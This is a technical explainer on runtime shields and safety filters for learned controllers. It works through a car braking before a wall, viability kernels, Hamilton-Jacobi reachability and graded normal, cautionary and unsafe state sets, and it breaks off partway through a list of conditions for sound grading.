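# Runtime shields and nested safe sets for learned controllers

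## Why put a shield around a learned controller?

A runtime shield sits between a controller and the machine it steers. It checks each action the controller proposes and blocks or changes any that could make a failure unavoidable. Engineers mostly put shields around learned controllers, which are programs, usually neural networks, that learn their behaviour from data or experience and that nobody has proved safe. Typical examples are networks that drive cars or fly drones. The simplest shields draw one boundary between safe and unsafe situations. More elaborate ones nest several regions and give the controller less freedom as the system moves outward through them.

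### A car and a wall

A car driving straight at a wall is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use it as a running example. Two numbers describe the car's situation, its distance from the wall and its speed, and together they make up its **state**. The **action** is whatever the controller can set at a given moment, here how hard to accelerate or brake. The **dynamics** are the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write this rule as

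$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the action and $w_k$ is a disturbance such as a gust of wind or a patch of ice. A **policy** $\pi$ picks an action for every state, so that $u_k = \pi(x_k)$. "Policy" and "controller" are two names for the same thing.

In **reinforcement learning**, the policy comes from trial and error. The car tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one (more, say, for parking quickly near the wall), and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The usual mathematical model is a **Markov decision process** (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone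 on a grid. If the drone heads north from one particular cell, it reaches the next cell north with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ the wind pushes it diagonally into a building.

This procedure does not rule out crashes. The learner has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict, and some of them end in a collision. Subtracting reward for each collision makes collisions rarer, but as Könighofer and colleagues note, even a fully trained policy that always takes its best-rated action is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe ones. Another common remedy is to limit the expected amount of damage. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object that a limit on an average still permits a catastrophe on an individual run. Schoellig and colleagues' table of the guarantees for each family of learning methods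 lists "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics.

### What testing and verification leave open

A learned controller can pass thorough testing without a failure and still fail too often in use. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ independent trials without a failure as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. Fifty perfect runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 5.8 per cent. According to Hobbs and colleagues, commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" only at about one in a billion flight hours. If each hour counts as one trial, demonstrating that rate would take around three billion hours without a failure, all flown with the same version of the software and in conditions that match those of later use.

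A good task score also doesn't guarantee that a controller is safe. In one experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross a slippery grid world to reach a goal without sliding into lava. The agent without a shield settled at a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

Offline verification tries to prove that a controller is safe over a whole region of inputs instead of testing it on samples. The engineer specifies the region, for instance every sensor reading that noise could produce when an obstacle lies straight ahead, and a solver either proves that no input in it yields a forbidden output or returns one that does. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), this problem is NP-hard, and the computation that exact methods need in the worst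 case grows exponentially with the size of the network. The tools have nevertheless become good. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool at the field's annual competition settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

That figure needs to be read with care, because many of the competition's problems concern only a small neighbourhood around a single data point, such as slight changes to one photograph. A controller needs a stronger guarantee, since the car must avoid the wall from every state it might reach. One benchmark, cersyve, does include properties that must hold across a whole bounded state space, but its twelve problems involve networks with only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and systems with two to six state variables.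 The largest image classifier in the competition has 138 million parameters, and nobody there attempts a proof over all possible images. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

Even a complete analysis of the network would leave out how the car moves. Marzari and colleagues observe that a policy can pass a local check at every step and still fail over a long run, because small errors compound and each action changes which states come next. A proof about collisions therefore has to cover the network and the dynamics together, over many steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a faster method for this joint problem, but reports that the best existing solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics that autonomous systems involve. Proof is already an option for small controllers, but solvers are still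 far from handling large networks, though that gap may well narrow.

A shield avoids the difficulty by requiring a safety proof for something smaller than the network. Whether the car can still stop depends on its distance, speed and brakes, not on its destination, its passengers' comfort or the millions of weights in the network. Könighofer and colleagues likewise drop features such as the temperature and the delivery address from their drone model, and they report that current methods can compute shields for models with billions of states. Hobbs and colleagues add that the proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to redo it each time they retrain the controller.

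The proof covers only the model of the environment. If the model omits a wall, or the vision system misclassifies the wall as open road, the shield offers no protection against hitting it.

### One cycle of the shielded loop

Suppose the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the controller issues a new command every tenth of a second. At $v$ metres per second, the car needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop.

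1. **Observe.** The sensors report a speed of 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a distance of 40 metres.
2. **Propose.** The learned controller requests an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared.
3. **Check.** The shield predicts the next state. A tenth of a second later the car would be 38 metres from the wall at 20.3 metres per second, and from there it would need 25.8 metres to stop.
4. **Pass or replace.** There is room to spare, so the command goes through unchanged.

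In a later cycle, the speed and the request are the same, but only 27.5 metres of road are left. If the shield allowed the request, after a tenth of a second the car would have 25.5 metres left and would need 25.8 to stop. It would not have hit anything yet, but braking could no longer prevent a collision, so the shield rejects the request. Because of doomed states like this, a shield has to check more than whether a request would cause an immediate collision.

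The designer chooses what the shield sends to the car instead. The shield can hand control to a **backup controller**, a simpler, trusted controller that keeps the system safe or restores safety. For the car, that means full braking. Or the shield can make the smallest correction that keeps the car safe, here reducing the acceleration from 3 to about 1.9 metres per second squared. Control engineers call a shield that adjusts continuous commands in this way a **safety filter**. Both options leave the car room to stop, but full braking would be much less comfortable for the driver.

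The backup controller matters even in the cycles when it does nothing, because the third step in effect checks whether full braking would still work from the next state. The choice of backup therefore needs care. Stopping suits a car, but Gao and colleagues point out that a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. For aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle that the plane can safely keep flying.

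### Before the choice or after it

In the cycle above, the shield acts after the controller has chosen, which Könighofer and colleagues call post-shielding. The alternative is pre-shielding, in which the shield first works out all the safe actions for the current state and the controller picks one of them. In the second car example, with commands restricted to whole numbers, the safe actions would run from full braking up to an acceleration of 1, so the controller could never request 3.

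The choice between pre-shielding and post-shielding is largely practical. Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the learning algorithm, which can rank the permitted actions by expected reward. The algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions. Several popular algorithms have versions that do, but Könighofer and colleagues consider pre-shielding hard to integrate with those that don't. Post-shielding works with almost any controller because it overwrites unsafe commands, but it must then find a sensible replacement. If the controller ranks its options, the shield can take the next one down the list; otherwise it can look for a safe action close to the rejected one. If a state has no safe action, both kinds of shield need a fallback specified by the designer, such as landing the drone or taking the least dangerous action available.

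### Two traditions with the same aims

Computer scientists and control engineers developed this design from different starting points. The word "shield" comes from computer science, where researchers first built shields for reactive systems, which respond continuously to their surroundings, and applied them to reinforcement learning around 2018. They model the world as a finite set of states that changes in discrete steps, like the drone's grid. They either treat the environment as an opponent in a game or assign probabilities to its moves. An algorithm then works backwards from the collisions to find which actions are safe in each state.

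Control engineers start from physical equations in which position and speed vary continuously. Oh and colleagues sort these engineers' safety filters into three families. Predictive filters simulate or optimise a trajectory at run time to check that a safe continuation exists. Filters based on barrier functions limit how fast the system may approach the edge of a known safe set. Reachability filters compute the largest possible safe set in advance and then keep the system from leaving it. In aerospace, the use of such filters is often called run time assurance.

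The two camps now overlap, since several groups compute shields for continuous systems by dividing the state space into cells. Both also have trouble scaling, because each additional state variable multiplies the number of possible states. Gao and colleagues note that the computation required by standard grid-based reachability methods grows exponentially with the number of variables. A small model is easier to verify than a large network, but this growth means the model has to stay small.

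What the two traditions want from a shield is much the same. Safety comes first, and taken alone it is trivial to achieve: a shield that brakes in every state keeps the car off the wall and makes it useless. Hence the interest in **permissiveness**, the degree to which a shield leaves the controller's safe behaviour untouched. Oh and colleagues define the ideal precisely. Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of actions that keep the system within the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever, and let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action the filter sends out when the controller proposes $a$ in state $s$. A perfect filter satisfies two conditions:

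- $\phi(s,a)$ lies in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ whatever the controller proposes;
- $\phi(s,a) = a$ whenever $a$ already lies in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$.

By this definition, the filter that trims the car's acceleration to 1.9 and the one that slams on the brakes are equally permissive, because both intervene at the same moment. The definition covers when to intervene but not how strongly. Hobbs and colleagues address strength with a separate requirement that the command sent to the machine stay as close as possible to the one the controller asked for.

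The remaining aim is a shield that does not depend on how the controller was produced. Such a shield needs the current state and the proposed action, but no information about the training. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) therefore places the shield outside the learner's update rule, so an engineer can choose the learning algorithm freely.

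A shield can also protect against the failure of a human controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same manoeuvre would have worked for a faulty autopilot. Hobbs and colleagues caution that this kind of protection supplements confidence in the main controller but does not replace it.

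So far every state has counted as either safe or unsafe, which is often too coarse. In *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026) give the example of a vehicle that cuts in too close ahead. The car behind has lost its safe spacing through no fault of its controller, but it can still avoid a collision. A single boundary gives no separate guarantee for that situation, so they place a second, failsafe boundary behind the first. Other designers divide the states into normal, cautionary and unsafe regions for the same reason.

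## When can a system be kept inside a set of states forever?

A shield lets a command through if the controller could still avoid failure forever from the state that follows. Before the shield can run, an engineer therefore has to work out which states have that property. The obvious candidate is the **constraint set**, which contains every state in which no failure has happened yet. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, describe it with a function $l$ that is non-negative exactly on this set:

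$$K = \{x : l(x) \ge 0\}$$

For the car, $l$ can simply be the distance to the wall. The states outside $K$ form the unsafe set.

The first example showed that "not yet failed" is too weak a test. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked and lethal at high speed. Both states are in the constraint set $K$. A shield that acted only at the edge of $K$ would intervene when the car reached the wall, too late to prevent a collision.

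### Invariant sets and the viability kernel

A set is **forward invariant** under a given controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. The property depends on both the set and the controller. For example, if the car's controller never brakes, the largest collision-free forward invariant set contains only the states in which the car stands still or moves away from the wall.

A set is **controlled invariant** if at least one controller makes it forward invariant. This is the property a shield needs, because the shield can impose such a controller when necessary. If wind, friction or other traffic affects the motion, the controller must keep the system in the set under every disturbance within assumed bounds. Control engineers call such a set a robust controlled invariant set.

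The **viability kernel** is the largest controlled invariant set inside the constraint set $K$. It always exists because any union of controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant. From any state in the union, the system can use the controller for a set that contains its starting state. From every state in the kernel, some choice of actions avoids failure forever. The remaining states in $K$ are the doomed states, from which every choice of actions eventually leads to failure.

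### Nagumo's condition

Nobody can check a set by following every trajectory forever. Fortunately, it is enough to look at the boundary. A continuous trajectory can only leave a set by crossing its boundary, so the set is forward invariant if the motion at every boundary point heads inwards or runs along the edge. The mathematician Nagumo proved a precise version in the 1940s. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, state it for a set $C = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$, where $h$ is a smooth function:

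$$C \text{ is forward invariant} \iff \dot h(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ whenever } h(x) = 0$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes as the system moves, so the condition means that $h$ must not be falling when it reaches zero.

The formula requires that the gradient of $h$ not vanish on the boundary. A point that drifts to the right at speed 1 will leave the set $x \le 0$. But if $h(x) = -x^3$ describes that set, then $\dot h = -3x^2$, which is zero at the boundary, so the set passes the test. Ames and colleagues note that an earlier statement of the main theorem on barrier functions left this condition out, although its proof relied on it. They also report that mathematicians rediscovered Nagumo's result several times, including around 1970 and in the 2000s, when researchers wanted to verify systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching.

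For a system with a controller, the condition is that at every boundary point, some available action $u$ must give $\dot h(x,u) \ge 0$. The car's constraint set fails this condition. If $h = d$, the distance to the wall, and $v$ is the closing speed, then $\dot h = -v$, which is negative at the wall whenever the car is still moving toward it. Braking doesn't appear in this expression because it changes the speed first and the distance only later.

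### The braking example

Give the car weaker brakes than before, with a maximum deceleration of $a = 5$ metres per second squared. Full braking from speed $v$ takes $v^2/(2a)$ metres, so the kernel should be

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

for a car moving towards the wall. (A car that stands still or backs away is safe at any distance.) At 10 metres per second, the boundary lies 10 metres from the wall.

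To confirm this, define the margin $m = d - v^2/(2a)$, the distance that full braking would leave between the car and the wall. If the car brakes at a rate $b$, then $\dot d = -v$ and $\dot v = -b$, so

$$\dot m = -v + \frac{v\,b}{a} = -v\left(1 - \frac{b}{a}\right)$$

While the car moves towards the wall, full braking ($b = a$) keeps the margin constant and any gentler command makes it shrink, so no command can make it grow.

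A car with $m \ge 0$ can therefore brake fully, which keeps $m$ constant, and stop $m$ metres from the wall. A car with $m < 0$ can't stop in time, because $m$ equals $d$ at standstill and a negative $m$ never reaches zero.

Suppose a car is 12 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second, so that $m = 2$. After one second of full braking, it is 4.5 metres away at 5 metres per second, and the margin is still $4.5 - 2.5 = 2$. After two seconds, it stops 2 metres from the wall. If it had coasted from the start instead, it would have used up the 2-metre margin in a fifth of a second. A car that starts 8 metres away at the same speed has $m = -2$. It is still in the constraint set, but it cannot avoid a crash. Even with full braking, it hits the wall after 1.1 seconds at about 4.5 metres per second.

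### Finding the kernel in a finite model

Most systems have no such formula, so a computer has to find the kernel. If the model has finitely many states and actions, the procedure is simple:

1. List all states in the constraint set.
2. Remove every state that has no action whose every possible outcome is on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

In symbols, with $w$ for the disturbance as before,

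$$K_0 = K, \qquad K_{i+1} = \{x \in K_i : \text{for some } u,\ f(x,u,w) \in K_i \text{ for all } w\}$$

Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems*, give a short proof that this works. The procedure must stop, because a finite list can only shrink finitely often. When it stops, every remaining state has an action that keeps the system on the list, so the list is controlled invariant. It is also the largest controlled invariant set inside $K$, because every other such set is on the list at the start, and no round removes its states, since each has an action that keeps the system in that set. They prove the result for a special class of systems, but this part of the argument works for any finite model.

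Computer scientists describe the same calculation as a **safety game**. The controller picks an action, the environment picks one of that action's possible outcomes, and the controller wins if the system never reaches an unsafe state. The kernel, which they call the winning region, is the set of states from which the controller can win whatever the environment does.

A small version of the car example illustrates the procedure. Let $d$ be the number of free cells in front of the car, from 0 to 6, and let its speed be 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. This gives 28 states, all in the constraint set. In each step, the car first moves forward by its current speed, and then the controller lowers the speed by 1, keeps it or raises it by 1, within the limits. The car collides if it has to move more than $d$ cells in a step. The table gives the smallest $d$ still on the list for each speed.

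| Speed | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Round 1 removes the six states in which the next move hits the wall. Round 2 removes three more. For instance, a car with speed 2 and two free cells survives the next move, but at best it ends up against the wall with speed 1, a state that round 1 removed. Round 3 removes the state with speed 3 and five free cells, and round 4 removes nothing. The kernel has 18 states, and a crash is unavoidable from the other 10.

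The thresholds 1, 3 and 6 follow the formula $v(v+1)/2$. The continuous formula with a deceleration of 1 gives $v^2/2$. The grid car needs a little more room because it travels a whole step at its old speed before the brakes take effect.

Disturbances make the kernel smaller. Suppose a gust can push the car one extra cell forward in any step in which it moves. An action now keeps a state on the list only if both possible outcomes are also on the list, and the thresholds rise to 2, 5 and 9. This road has only six free cells, so no state with speed 3 remains on the list.

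### Why this gives the most permissive shield

Once the kernel is available, the shield permits an action if all its possible outcomes lie in the kernel and blocks it otherwise. In the grid without gusts, a car with speed 2 and four free cells may only brake. With five free cells, it may also hold its speed. A car with speed 1 and four free cells may take any action.

The shield never runs out of actions, because every state in the kernel has at least one permitted action. No other shield could permit more actions and still guarantee safety, because every blocked action has at least one possible outcome outside the kernel. That outcome is either a collision or a state that the procedure removed in some round. From a removed state, every action can lead to a collision or to a state removed in an earlier round, so a run of bad outcomes leads to a collision within a fixed number of steps, whatever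 the controller does. Cano and colleagues call this shield minimally interfering because it disables an action exactly when allowing it would make a guarantee impossible. It also meets both of Oh and colleagues' conditions for a perfect filter.

Because the guarantee must hold with certainty, the procedure treats a one-in-a-million gust the same as a likely one. A shield that may accept a small risk could therefore permit more actions. A later section covers random outcomes.

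The argument also holds only if the state contains everything the safety rule refers to. Cano and colleagues study rules that limit acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) when the model records only positions. A rule about the $k$-th derivative of position then depends on the last $k+1$ positions. They prove that storing the last $k$ positions in the shield is always sufficient, and that some problems need all $k$. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with $k$. To reduce the work, they solve the rules for position, speed and acceleration in that order, and discard every history from which a lower-level rule cannot be guaranteed. In one test on a 470 by 120 grid, this discarded about 90 per cent of the histories and cut the computing time from 48 to 19 seconds, while the standard construction had not finished after a minute. The speedup disappears on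 problems where the lower levels rule out few histories.

### The continuous version: Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The list in the finite procedure records only whether a state is safe. It can just as well record by how much. The **safety value function** $V(x)$ is the best achievable worst margin: for each possible control signal, take the smallest value of $l$ along the whole future trajectory, then choose the signal that makes this smallest value as large as possible. Without disturbances,

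$$V(x) = \sup_{u(\cdot)} \ \inf_{t \ge 0} \ l(x(t))$$

*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) uses the same definition over a finite time horizon. The viability kernel is the set where $V(x) \ge 0$, provided a best control signal exists. For the car, the best control is full braking, and the distance is smallest once the car has stopped, so $V$ equals the margin $m$ from the braking example.

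A disturbance turns this into a game between the controller, which tries to make the worst margin large, and an assumed opponent, which uses the disturbance to make it small. The opponent has the advantage of being able to respond to the controller's current choice, though not to future ones. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that the guarantee has to cover whichever possible gust happens to be worst for the chosen control, even though real wind does not react to the controller. If a slope or a tailwind can push the car forward at up to 1 metre per second squared, the dependable deceleration falls from 5 to 4, and the boundary at 10 metres per second moves from 10 to 12.5 metres.

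In discrete time, an algorithm can compute $V$ by starting from $V_0 = l$ and repeating

$$V_{i+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\, l(x),\ \max_u \min_w V_i\big(f(x,u,w)\big) \Big\}$$

Each round takes the smaller of the current margin and the best margin the controller can secure from the next state onwards. The states with $V_i \ge 0$ are exactly those on the list $K_i$, so this is the earlier procedure with numbers in place of yes-or-no answers.

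In continuous time, the repetition becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. With $f$ now giving the velocity $\dot x$, Fisac and colleagues write it as

$$\min\Big\{\, l(x) - V(x,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_w \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,w) \Big\} = 0$$

A solver starts at the end of a time horizon $T$, where $V(x,T) = l(x)$, and works backwards. As the horizon grows, the solution inside the safe set stops depending on time and gives $V(x)$. As a check, the gradient of $V$ for the car is $\nabla V = (1, -v/a)$ and the car's motion is $(-v, -b)$. Their dot product is $-v + vb/a$, the same expression as $\dot m$. Its largest value is zero, reached under full braking.

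Researchers often start from the unsafe set and compute the **backward reachable tube**, the set of states from which the disturbance can force the system into the unsafe set despite the best control. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. The unsafe set contains the states in which they are closer than that, and the tube adds those from which the controlled aircraft can't keep the required distance if the other makes the worst possible manoeuvres.

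### Acting only at the boundary

The equation also gives a controller. In each state, the safest action $\kappa^*(x)$ is the one that maximises $\min_w \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,w)$. Fisac and colleagues use the learned controller's action while $V(x)$ is positive and switch to $\kappa^*(x)$ when $V(x)$ is zero or less.

This leaves the learned controller free in the interior of the kernel. The safe action takes over at the boundary, because the system can only leave through it. A digital shield that checks only every tenth of a second has to act slightly earlier, which is why the shield in the first example predicted the next state. Fisac and colleagues combined the boundary rule with an online check of the model and tested it on a quadrotor that was learning by trial and error to follow a vertical path close to the ground. The quadrotor learned a suitable controller without crashing, even though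 the safety analysis treated it as a point mass.

The value function yields more than one safe set. For every $c \ge 0$, the set $\{x : V(x) \ge c\}$ is controlled invariant and lies inside the constraint set. If there is no disturbance and an optimal control signal exists, the proof takes two lines:

1. Start from a state with $V(x) \ge c$ and apply the optimal control; by the definition of $V$, the margin $l$ stays at or above $c$ forever.
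2. From any later state on this trajectory, the rest of the same control signal still keeps the margin at or above $c$, so $V \ge c$ there too, and the trajectory never leaves the set.

Fisac and colleagues use the differential equation to prove the corresponding result for systems with disturbances. In the braking example, at 10 metres per second, the sets for $c = 0$, $2$ and $5$ begin 10, 12 and 15 metres from the wall. Each set lies inside the one before, and full braking keeps the car in any of them. Designers can use such a family to grade states, as the next section describes. Fisac and colleagues also show that one of these sets remains invariant under the safe controller as long as the assumed bound on the disturbance is correct on the surface $V = c$, even if it is wrong elsewhere.

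The condition that an optimal control exists is needed because the theory is more delicate exactly at $V = 0$ than many papers assume. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) corrects several published theorems on this point. In one of its counterexamples, a point moves steadily towards an obstacle at the origin. The controller can push it sideways with any strength between $-1$ and $1$, while the disturbance can push only with strength exactly $-1$ or $1$. The value at the starting state is 0, so the standard theorem implies that the disturbance can force a collision, but the controller can always avoid one. Because the disturbance cannot push with strength zero, the controller can wait until the disturbance has moved the point off the centre line, then push it further in that direction. The disturbance can then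 at best cancel the controller's push, so it can never bring the point back.

The set of safe states also depends on whether touching the obstacle counts as a failure. If it does, the safe states are those with $V > 0$, which excludes a car that would stop with its bumper exactly against the wall. Hirsch and colleagues say that practitioners need not worry about these issues for now, and a shield that keeps $V$ slightly above zero avoids them anyway.

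### The cost of a grid

The equation rarely has a closed-form solution, so a solver stores $V$ at the points of a grid. With 100 points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points. Four variables need 100 million, and eight need $10^{16}$. Because of this growth, engineers have usually computed the value function in advance, over minutes or hours, and looked it up during operation.

Faster hardware and software have changed this for small systems. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver that runs on a single workstation graphics card. It handles a four-variable pursuit problem with 31 points per variable, or about 920,000 points, in 16 milliseconds, which is fast enough to recompute the safe set in every control cycle. With 51 points per variable, it takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times the length of a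 control cycle at 30 cycles per second. Weekly and Bayen write that the exponential growth remains and that they "only move the constants". They have not yet tested the solver as a safety filter; their closed-loop demonstration assigns simulated firefighting drones to fires.

A grid also introduces errors. Weekly and Bayen found that in their four-variable cases, switching from double to single precision changed the classification of up to 0.1 per cent of the cells, and they advise treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain. An engineer who wants a guarantee can round every error towards caution, but this makes the computed safe set smaller. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) bounds this loss by computing two approximations on the same grid. One lies inside the true safe region and yields a valid controller, while the other contains the true region and is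 used only for comparison. The gap between them is the most that the inner approximation can have left out.

Structure in the dynamics can greatly reduce the time and memory needed. In many driving problems, a safe state remains safe if the car has more room or less speed. We then need to store only one number per column of the grid, like the smallest safe distance for each speed in the table above. Sonmez and colleagues find each of these numbers by binary search and process all columns in parallel. On three-variable driving problems, their method handles grids of $10^9$ cells in under 50 milliseconds and $10^{14}$ cells in at most 70 seconds. However, it works only for systems with this ordering property, and storage still grows exponentially, with one variable fewer in the exponent.

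Another way to exploit structure is to split the system into smaller parts. Bansal and colleagues report that for some systems the result is exact even when the parts share variables, and they give examples with six-variable and ten-variable quadrotor models. Neural networks can also approximate $V$ in higher dimensions, but these approximations are harder to certify, a problem covered in a later section.

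### Alternatives to a grid

A shield can keep the system safe using any controlled invariant set inside the constraint set, not just the whole kernel. A smaller set merely makes the shield intervene more often, so methods that avoid a grid can be used even if they find only part of the kernel.

One method is to search for a formula. The engineer fixes the form of a function, typically a polynomial of fixed degree with unknown coefficients, and uses an optimisation program to find coefficients that satisfy a condition like Nagumo's. The result is a certificate, because anyone can check the condition without simulating trajectories. For the car, $h = 2ad - v^2$ works. It is non-negative exactly when $d \ge v^2/(2a)$, and under full braking $\dot h = -2av + 2av = 0$. This polynomial of degree two describes the kernel exactly for a car moving towards the wall.

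The number of unknowns grows much more slowly than the number of grid points. A polynomial of degree four in eight variables has 495 coefficients, compared with $10^{16}$ grid points. However, few kernels have a shape that a low-degree polynomial can describe exactly, so the polynomial may cover only part of the kernel, and a higher degree makes the optimisation much harder. If the program finds no certificate, the system may still be safe. Bansal and colleagues add that such methods suit systems with polynomial dynamics, whereas Hamilton-Jacobi methods handle general nonlinear dynamics and sets of any shape.

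The remaining option is to build $S$ from a backup controller. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) assumes such a controller and a small set $S_0$ that it never leaves, such as the states in which the car stands still in front of the wall. The paper defines $S$ as the set of all states from which the backup controller reaches $S_0$ after a fixed time without leaving the constraint set on the way. This set is controlled invariant and contains $S_0$. The filter doesn't need to store $S$, because it can check whether the current state belongs to $S$ by simulating the backup controller once from that state. In a highway simulation with an eight-variable car model, the three filters compared in the paper took between 3 and 28 milliseconds per step on average.

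The backup plan determines how much of the kernel $S$ covers. If the plan is full braking and allows enough time to stop, the car's $S$ is the entire kernel. If the plan brakes at a comfortable 2.5 metres per second squared, a car moving at 10 metres per second must be at least 20 metres from the wall to be in $S$, so the shield excludes distances between 10 and 20 metres at that speed. If the car could also steer around the wall, a plan that only brakes would leave out every state from which the car must swerve to avoid hitting it.

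The same thing happens in a simulation by Kim and colleagues in which a robot's task takes it past a round obstacle on one side, but its backup plan always leads to a line on the other side. Filters that check whether the robot could switch to the backup almost at once reject many states from which it could safely continue and switch later (a later section covers when to switch). A second backup plan helps, because the union of two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant. A car that can either brake or swerve may use every state from which at least one of the two works, and the check requires one more simulation per cycle.

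## How can normal, cautionary and unsafe states be specified?

A shield whose only boundary is the viability kernel may switch suddenly from no restriction to full braking. A graded design adds a second boundary inside the kernel, so that restrictions begin while a mild correction is still enough.

### Which sets are nested

On the floor plan of a warehouse, a pillar is the unsafe core, a ring of caution surrounds it, and open floor surrounds the ring. The drawing suggests three nested sets with the unsafe one in the middle. As sets of states, however, the three are disjoint, since a robot in the ring is neither on the open floor nor inside the pillar. The sets that nest are those in which the shield lets the system operate. If $N$ is the normal set, $C$ the cautionary band, $V$ the viability kernel and $K$ the constraint set, then

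$$N \subseteq N \cup C = V \subseteq K$$

States in $K$ but outside the kernel $V$ are doomed, and states outside $K$ are unsafe. The normal set is therefore the innermost permitted set, even when a diagram shows it on the outside. If an engineer has found only part of the kernel, that smaller controlled invariant set replaces $V$.

The controller has fewer permitted commands as the system moves outward through these sets. In the normal set, it may choose almost any command. In the cautionary band, it has fewer choices, and at the band's outer edge perhaps only one. In a doomed state, no command is safe, so the designer has to specify a last-resort action.

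### Grading the car by braking effort

The car in the braking example can slow down at no more than 5 metres per second squared. At distance $d$ and speed $v$, a stop exactly at the wall takes a constant deceleration of

$$r = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

This number can measure urgency. Suppose the designer counts braking at up to 2 metres per second squared as gentle. States with $r \le 2$ then form the normal set, those with $r$ between 2 and 5 form the cautionary band, and those with a larger $r$ are doomed. In terms of distance, gentle braking is enough if $d \ge v^2/4$, and full braking is enough if $d \ge v^2/10$.

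| Speed | Doomed | Cautionary band | Normal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | below 2.5 m | 2.5 to 6.25 m | from 6.25 m |
| 10 m/s | below 10 m | 10 to 25 m | from 25 m |
| 20 m/s | below 40 m | 40 to 100 m | from 100 m |

If the car brakes at a rate $b$, the required deceleration changes at the rate

$$\dot r = \frac{v}{d}\,(r - b)$$

Braking harder than $r$ makes the situation less urgent, and braking more gently makes it more urgent, so a simple rule for the band is to permit only commands that brake harder than $r$. At 15 metres and 10 metres per second, for instance, $r$ is 3.3, so the controller may choose any deceleration between 3.3 and 5. If it chooses 5, the car returns to the normal set after 0.85 seconds, when it is 8.3 metres from the wall and moving at 5.8 metres per second. The car is closer to the wall, but gentle braking is once again enough to stop it. At 10 metres and 10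 metres per second, full braking is the only option left.

This rule makes the shield less permissive than it could be. From 15 metres away, the most permissive shield would let the car coast for another half second and then require full braking. Braking half a second earlier makes the stop gentler and gives some protection if the brakes are slightly weaker than modelled.

The boundary of the warning zone has to depend on every state variable that affects whether the car can stop, so a fixed distance from the wall is not enough. A zone that starts 12 metres from the wall works at 10 metres per second, though it starts late, because $r$ is already 4.2 when the car enters. At 20 metres per second the car needs 40 metres to stop. By the time the warning comes, it has been unable to stop in time for 28 metres, and even with full braking from there it hits the wall at 16.7 metres per second. A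 zone of 40 metres would only just cover that speed, and it would restrict a car at 5 metres per second that can stop in 2.5 metres.

### What makes a grading sound

Drawing two boundaries is easy, but they are only useful under certain conditions:

1. The normal set lies inside the kernel, with enough room between the two boundaries that the system cannot cross the band before the shield reacts.
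2. In every state of the band, the shield permits at least one action that keeps the system in the kernel.
3. Either the controller never leaves the normal set, or the system can always return to it from the band.
4. The shield relaxes its limits at a threshold further inside than the one at which it tightens them.

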